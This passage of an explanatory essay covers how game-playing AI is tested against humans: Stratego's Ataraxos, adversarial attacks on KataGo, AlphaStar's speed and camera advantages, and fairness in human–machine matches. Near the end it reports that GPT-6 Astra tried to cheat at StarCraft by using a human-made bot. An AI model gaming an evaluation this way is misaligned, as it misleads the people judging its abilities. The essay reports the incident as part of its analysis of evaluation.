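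In the paper's tests, AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so researchers needed only about a tenth as many games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports a similar reduction of 68 per cent over a million hands of no-limit hold'em. In the example above, this would lower the number of hands needed from one million to about 100,000. Researchers have used the method to evaluate DeepStack and Pluribus, a six-player poker program. A simpler technique is to deal the same cards twice and have the players swap places. None of these techniques helps if the opponents are too weak, or too unprepared, to find the program's faults.

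### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Stratego has no dice or shuffled cards, but its results still vary because players randomise their play. Sokota and colleagues designed their main test of Ataraxos to account for this variation and to give a human a fair chance to exploit the AI. Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings.

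The match was 20 games over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to rest and prepare. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so any weakness he found would still be there in later games. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, which gave him a reason to keep looking for weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered the fixed policy a large handicap for Ataraxos. The policy was still random, and Ataraxos drew a new setup for each game.

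Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 per cent if each draw counts as half a win. If both players had been equally likely to win each of the 16 games that were not drawn, the probability of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of them would have been (16 + 1) / 2^16, or about 0.00026.

This calculation assumes that the games were independent and that the odds never changed. Sokota and colleagues say this was not so, because people change their approach from game to game. The test also checks only whether Ataraxos was more likely to win than to lose, not by how much. Under the same assumptions, the 16 games are consistent with a true winning share between about 70 and almost 100 per cent.

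The match is good evidence that a top player who knew the policy was fixed could not find a way to beat it within 20 games. It is weaker evidence about exploitability in the strict sense, which depends on how well the best possible reply would do. That reply would do at least as well as Niemeijer did, and perhaps much better, since he played only 20 games and a learning program could play millions against the same policy. The records of all 20 games are public in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, and the program's code is also public, so others can look for weaknesses he missed.

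Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against attendees at the Stratego world championship in August 2025, winning 38 and losing 2. These games test the first notion of strength. They covered a wider range of players and styles than the match did, but they were not played under championship conditions, and the players had less opportunity to study the program.

In Barrage Stratego, the policy network without search played 50 games each against the players ranked third and fourth in the world. It won 36 to 12 and 29 to 17, with the rest drawn. Some margins were much narrower than in the full game. Sokota and colleagues caution that randomising can make the gap between two players look smaller than their results against a third player would suggest, so they call Elo ratings useful but flawed for Stratego.

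### Ratings from games against strangers

DeepMind tested AlphaStar in 2019 on StarCraft II's public ranking system, where it placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The ranking system chose AlphaStar's opponents, and AlphaStar played under an anonymous account name. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". An opponent who lost to an unusual attack might never meet the program again, and would not know that it was a program with a fixed policy. The team cut an earlier test short when AlphaStar's anonymity broke down after 50 games.

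The rating is therefore strong evidence that AlphaStar often beat the usual field, but weak evidence of how it would have done against a professional with three weeks to practise against it. Sokota and colleagues make the same criticism of DeepNash's results on the website Gravon, where opponents did not know they were playing a program and had no reason to look for its weaknesses. They also say that few strong players still used the site by 2022. The objections are sound, though Sokota's team had an interest in raising them because it set out to surpass DeepNash.

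The AlphaStar team did take exploitation seriously in training. Besides training the exploiters described earlier, it made the main programs play most often against the opponents they beat least often, because a policy with a good average win rate might still be easy to exploit. In one ablation, a program that trained only against its current self reached an internal rating of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 of one that also played past versions. But against the past version it beat least often, its win rate was only 46 per cent on average, compared with about 70 per cent for the other program. Later in the full training run, the main programs also became better at beating a separate set of opponents they had not trained against. This suggests that they were becoming more robust, although no human took part in that test.

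### Exploits against Go programs

Strong programs can be exploited even in Go, where no information is hidden. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won with a "cyclic" attack, which leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring before KataGo detects the threat. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the paper's authors, a skilled Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

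KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made attacks harder but did not stop them. A newly trained opponent won 65 per cent of games against a version of the improved program that searched 4,096 positions per move. After the developer added more examples, another new opponent, which attacked a larger ring, won 56 per cent of games against a version that searched 65,536 positions per move. People find most of these positions easy to handle.

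In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in a three-game series. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but a human had already beaten it in unofficial games with the cyclic attack. Shin also started each game with a two-stone handicap, as *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports. That article describes his first win as the first by a professional over KataGo in an official game.

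羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points after choosing an opening that left KataGo less open space in which to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Both winning margins were smaller than his head start, so the series is no evidence that he could beat KataGo on even terms. His approach also looks different from the cyclic attack, because he protected a lead with strong, careful play and did not rely on a blind spot in the program.

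In both kinds of game, a program can beat almost everyone and still lose to an opponent who has studied it, but the weaknesses differ in kind. KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it misjudges certain positions. If it judged every position correctly, even an opponent who knew all its moves in advance could not exploit it. With hidden information, a policy can be exploitable even though no single action is a mistake, as when a defender in the air-or-ground game builds anti-air weapons too often.

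Hidden information also affects how an opponent finds a weakness. A Go player who discovers a position that the program misjudges can try to steer later games towards it. An attacker in the air-or-ground game has to estimate how often the defender makes each choice. Suppose a defender builds anti-air weapons in 80 per cent of games, when the equilibrium share is 55 per cent. Even if the attacker can see after each game what the defender built, they need about a dozen games to be fairly sure of the difference. The attacker could then lower the defender's chance of winning from 58.2 to 48 per cent by always building ground units. They would need many more games to notice that gain in the results.

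## Comparing machines with humans who see less

When a program wins after taking in more information than its opponent could, critics often object that the win does not show what it seems to show. Applied to AlphaStar's first victories over StarCraft II professionals, the argument runs as follows:

1. AlphaStar won.
2. During the games, it took in information that a human could not take in.
3. This extra information could have decided the games.
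4. So the wins do not show that AlphaStar made better decisions than its opponents.

The argument concludes only that the wins alone would not prove AlphaStar made better decisions, though it may well have. Its third premise is easy to defend because it claims only that the extra information *could* have decided the games. Almost any difference between two players could do that, so the objection is weak without some reason to think the information did matter.

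### Ten wins in December 2018

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a top professional with the Zerg race. AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, so TLO had to use Protoss, which he played well enough for the top league but less well than Zerg. A week later, AlphaStar won all five games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019.

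The professionals played a different agent in each game, chosen from the hundreds DeepMind had trained, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might be missing in the next. Each agent had also practised for up to 200 years of play, far more than any human could.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the results. If MaNa and AlphaStar had been equally likely to win each game, MaNa would have lost all five in one of every 32 such series on average.

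The second premise is true in a limited sense. AlphaStar did not have to move a camera in these games, but the fog of war still limited what it could see. MaNa could have looked up any one of the details AlphaStar received, but not all of them at once.

A comment by MaNa suggests how this could have affected the games. He said playing AlphaStar had made him realise "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes". One way to force mistakes is to attack in two places at once, because the opponent has to choose where to look. Some of MaNa's skill lay in exploiting that limit, which AlphaStar did not have.

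### Speed as a rival explanation

AlphaStar may also have won because it was faster. DeepMind at first presented it as the slower side, with an average of 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and a reaction time of about 350 milliseconds. But many of professionals' actions achieve nothing. In a clarification five days after the broadcast, DeepMind explained that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

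Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked recordings of the games to see when each side acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds had a rate of 495 actions per minute, compared with 615 for MaNa's. MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving any orders. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game, as it moved individual units, concentrated their fire and used their special abilities.

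To find out how fast humans are in battle, Korzekwa examined 15 more games between professionals, each with at least one player known for speed. The table compares peak speeds measured over five seconds.

| Player and situation | Actions per minute |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | Often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals in combat | Mostly 200 to 350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
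| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

At 500 actions per minute, AlphaStar carried out about 42 actions in five seconds, while the winning professional with the lowest peak managed about 18. Korzekwa found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar kept up more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat. Excluding wasted actions and orders to buildings, he could not confirm that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute.

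Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks this is harder to prove than many critics assumed. He judged by eye which moments were combat and says he is not an expert on the game. But his choice of fast players should, if anything, have made the humans look better, and the difference is too large for a few misjudged moments to remove.

AlphaStar's speed and its wider view also reinforced each other. A human fighting in three places has to keep moving the camera, which leaves less time for giving orders. AlphaStar could use a whole burst of actions to command units anywhere on the map, and Korzekwa notes that it did so to great effect against MaNa. Without the wider view, it would have had to use some of those actions to move the camera, and at human speed it could not have acted on everything it saw. If each advantage was worth less without the other, it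 makes little sense to ask what share of the wins came from each.

DeepMind argued instead that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its interface. It cited the similar internal ratings of two agents it later trained, one with a camera and one without. But DeepMind describes the two agents as differing only in their interface, so comparing them can't show how either would have played at human speed. Their ratings also came from games against other agents, which may not have tried to overload an opponent's attention as a professional would.

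### The game AlphaStar lost

During the January broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against a prototype that had to move a camera. He won by harassing it with small attacks, which it handled badly. The result seemed to confirm that the earlier agents had depended on their wider view.

Korzekwa considers three explanations. The prototype may not have coped with the camera, it may have had too little training, or AlphaStar may have had obvious flaws all along, one of which MaNa finally found. He thinks the camera and the training mattered most.

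The prototype seemed less able than the December agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. With a camera, it had to remember what was happening off-screen instead of observing it at every step. It had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa compares it with the agents that had played TLO, which had a similar amount of training and lost 94 per cent of their training games against the agents that went on to beat MaNa.

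That is a gap of about 480 points on the usual Elo scale. AlphaStar's imitation agents with and without a camera differed by only about 220 points in their results against a built-in bot. The two figures come from different agents and opponents, but they suggest that a week of training could matter more than a camera.

However, the new camera agent trained against opponents that were already strong, and within a week it passed 7,000 points on DeepMind's internal scale. The agents that beat MaNa in December were rated nearly 7,000. If the prototype in the broadcast was as strong as these ratings imply, lack of training does not explain the loss.

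A flaw that the league's agents never learned to exploit would not have shown up in ratings based on their games. Korzekwa points out that nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the agents had met MaNa's kind of harassment in training. The third explanation therefore deserves more weight than he gives it. It may also overlap with the first, since a program that has to choose where to look has more trouble handling small attacks. To separate the two, MaNa would have had to try the same attacks against the agents that played without a camera.

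A single game is also little evidence. A common rule of thumb for estimating a player's chance of winning is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. The rule gives AlphaStar a 1 in 7 chance of losing its next game after five wins and no losses, even if its strength has not changed.

### Playing under tighter limits

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that a new version of AlphaStar would play on StarCraft II's European ranking system, against people who had agreed to take part. This version had a limited camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind counted camera movements towards the limit, so AlphaStar, like a human, had to give up other actions to look around. Depending on its race, it averaged about 200 to 260 actions per minute on the game's own counter, while its opponents averaged about 230 to 320.

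Vinyals and colleagues also used a reduced version of their training to test how much the speed limit mattered. An agent allowed half as many actions reached an internal rating of 1536, compared with 1540 under the normal limit. Raising the limit made agents weaker, possibly because they concentrated on controlling units in battle instead of learning varied strategies. AlphaStar therefore didn't need great speed to do well against other programs. This may not hold against humans, because a burst of actions that another program can withstand might still overwhelm a person.

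The final Protoss, Terran and Zerg versions played 30 ranked games each and reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. This placed AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players. The objection applies much less to this result than to the December matches, because AlphaStar beat most of its opponents with a narrower view and tighter speed limits than it had then.

The result is less impressive when AlphaStar is compared with professionals. To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the 200 most recent games of the professional player TLO and got a rating of 6,334. By their formula, AlphaStar would have won about 46 per cent of its games against him as Protoss, 31 per cent as Terran and 19 per cent as Zerg.

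Several things besides the new limits could explain why these figures differ from the 5–0 result in December. TLO was not playing his main race in that match, and the later AlphaStar had to learn all three races and several maps instead of one of each. DeepMind had also changed how it trained the agents.

AlphaStar made some plainly bad decisions in ranked games. Korzekwa watched recordings that players had shared of games against accounts they believed to be AlphaStar. In these games, it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and stuck with failing plans. MaNa also said that he could still spot weaknesses in the final version. AlphaStar must have made up for such mistakes elsewhere, perhaps through precise control of its units. It could therefore win most of its games without making better decisions than its opponents in every part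 of the game.

### What a fair match would require

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between humans and computers, so they worked with professional players and Blizzard staff to decide on the camera, speed limits and delays. TLO, who was part of the team, wrote that the 2019 version was precise but did not feel superhuman. He found it better than humans in some ways, worse in others, and "very fair" overall. He also said that the new limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the version in the January match, which suggests that the criticism of the earlier conditions had some merit.

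OpenAI conceded less about OpenAI Five, which played without a camera. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this introduced "significant bias" into comparisons with humans. They may be right that the view matters less in Dota 2 than in StarCraft, because each player controls a single hero and has fewer places to watch. But they report no test of the claim, and a camera did make a difference when AlphaStar's designers tested one.

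*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) treats a player's view of the game as only one part of fairness. It calls a contest unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not affect the game. Physical strength, for example, should affect the result in weightlifting but not in chess. The paper lists seven ways a human and a program can differ. The table applies this list to the matches of December 2018.

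| Dimension | What it compares | AlphaStar and the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | AlphaStar read a list of all visible units, while humans watched a screen |
| Output | How each side acts, and how fast | AlphaStar gave exact orders in very fast bursts, without a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Up to 200 years for an agent, part of a lifetime for a human |
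| Knowledge | Access to what others have learned | AlphaStar had studied human games, while the professionals met a new agent each time |
| Computing power | Resources for thinking | One desktop graphics processor and one human brain, with no agreed way to compare them |
| Psychology | Fear, fatigue and pressure | Only the humans were affected |
| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game | The humans had the advantage |

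When two humans compete, the rules usually regulate input and output, for instance through weight classes or equipment bans. Differences in the other dimensions count as part of a player's skill. A grandmaster who knows more openings than her opponent has earned that advantage, but people may call the same knowledge unfair in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues argue that nobody can make a completely fair comparison. To match a human in every dimension, a machine would need a similar body, mind and life history, and would in effect be a human. They conclude that no win in a single game can show human-level intelligence.

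This is convincing as a warning against broad claims about intelligence, but the objection to AlphaStar is much narrower. Researchers can answer it by bringing the program's view and speed close to a human's and seeing whether it still wins. The two sides would still differ in training, fatigue and general knowledge, just as two human players do. Canaan and colleagues also say that game results can be meaningful without perfect fairness, and that later systems often win with fewer advantages. AlphaStar's development during 2019 fits this pattern.

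Even a fair match would not explain why one side won. Volz and Naujoks (2020) point out in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* that the systems behind famous wins over humans are large, have many interacting parts, and often have no comparable rival to test against. They recommend tests with many separate tasks, and detailed reports on what each task demands and how much computation each program uses. If a program failed only on tasks that require watching several places at once, that would be better evidence about the value of sight than a single match with a champion.

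### What the 2016 survey asked for

Whether AlphaStar succeeded also depends on the goal. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked experts when a program given only a video of the screen would be able to beat the top human StarCraft II players at least half the time. The median expert gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2021, according to Korzekwa, who worked for the group.

AlphaStar never attempted this, since even the 2019 version with a camera relied on structured input. It could not have met the survey's definition, no matter how many professionals it beat, so Korzekwa treated the forecast as still open in September 2019.

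Early that year, he had also asked 20 friends, colleagues and other acquaintances a stricter version of the question, about a program that sees only the screen, has human speed and reactions, and is clearly better than the best players. The median answer was that such a program was about two years away.

A program that plays from the screen must find units visually, tell them apart when they overlap, and remember what it saw before the camera moved. Whether these skills should count depends on what researchers want to learn. DeepMind and OpenAI were mainly interested in strategy and long-term planning. Canaan and colleagues argued in 2019 that strictly requiring screen images would delay research on games until others had solved computer vision. That argument is weaker now that general-purpose models can take images as input.

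Giving a program the screen image doesn't make its input equal to a human's either. The program can measure the exact distance between two units in pixels, which helps with tasks such as checking whether a spell will reach. It can also process the whole image in equal detail, whereas a human sees sharply only near the point they are looking at, and so has to choose where on the screen to look even when the camera is still.

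### General-purpose models

General-purpose models play games through software, often called a *harness*, that passes them information and carries out their choices. Two models using different harnesses can therefore have very different information about the same game.

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini played early Pokémon games using screenshots and facts read from the game's memory. Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue*, but the independent developer who ran it warned against comparing the two models, because their harnesses gave them different information and tools.

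Reading a game's memory can be fair, depending on which facts the software passes to the model. A character's position is also visible on the screen, so reporting it only provides structured input. But if the software reports an item hidden in a room the character has not yet entered, it gives the model some access to the full state. A fair comparison therefore needs a list of the facts passed on, not just a statement that the model "sees the screen".

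Some language models have played StarCraft II from written summaries of the game, at about the level of Gold league players. In other contests, the model does not follow the game as it happens. In LLM Skirmish, for example, models write programs that then compete in a real-time strategy game. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in one ranking, with 85 wins and 15 losses. LLM Skirmish tests both strategy and programming, so the natural human opponent would be a programmer rather than a professional StarCraft player.

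A model may also try to have another program play for it. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by using a human-made bot. Even if the model saw no more of the map than a human player would, a win with that bot would have been poor evidence of how well the model itself makes decisions.

The surrounding software can also remove time pressure. When GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal*, the game paused while the model computed each move, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. The run took roughly 24 hours and about 3,300 steps, or about 26 seconds per step. AlphaStar, by contrast, usually received a new observation of the game after about a third of a second.

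Pausing a puzzle game while a program chooses its move does little harm, but in StarCraft it would undo most of the effect of restricting the program to a camera view. The program could move the camera to every battle before acting, so a limit on what it can see also requires a limit on how long it can look.

Turn-based games avoid this difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9 per cent with a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. This helped Astra build on its earlier work, much as a human remembers what they have already tried. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Fast clicking can't explain a low action count in a turn-based game, so this is more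 direct evidence of good decisions than AlphaStar's wins in December 2018.

The most ambitious proposal for a match on human terms came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models. In November 2025, he suggested that Grok 5 play the best human team at *League of Legends*, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2, during 2026. Under his conditions, reported in GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, see no more than a person with normal eyesight, and react and click no faster than a human. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. The team had won the title three years in a row, according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*.

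These conditions would address much of the dispute about AlphaStar, since Grok would have neither structured input nor a view of the whole map at once. The rule on clicking would also have to limit short bursts as well as average speed, because AlphaStar was slower than MaNa on average but made faster bursts of useful actions in battle. The organisers would also have to decide whether to let five copies of Grok share information faster than human teammates can talk.

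The match does not seem to have taken place. On 7 December 2026, 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported that xAI had still not released Grok 5. Musk had suggested on 10 November that it might need another two or three months. Its predecessor was also unfinished at that point and had just begun reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

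A StarCraft II match on Musk's terms would be much closer to what the 2016 survey described than AlphaStar's games were. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether any program could beat the best StarCraft II players using only the screen image.
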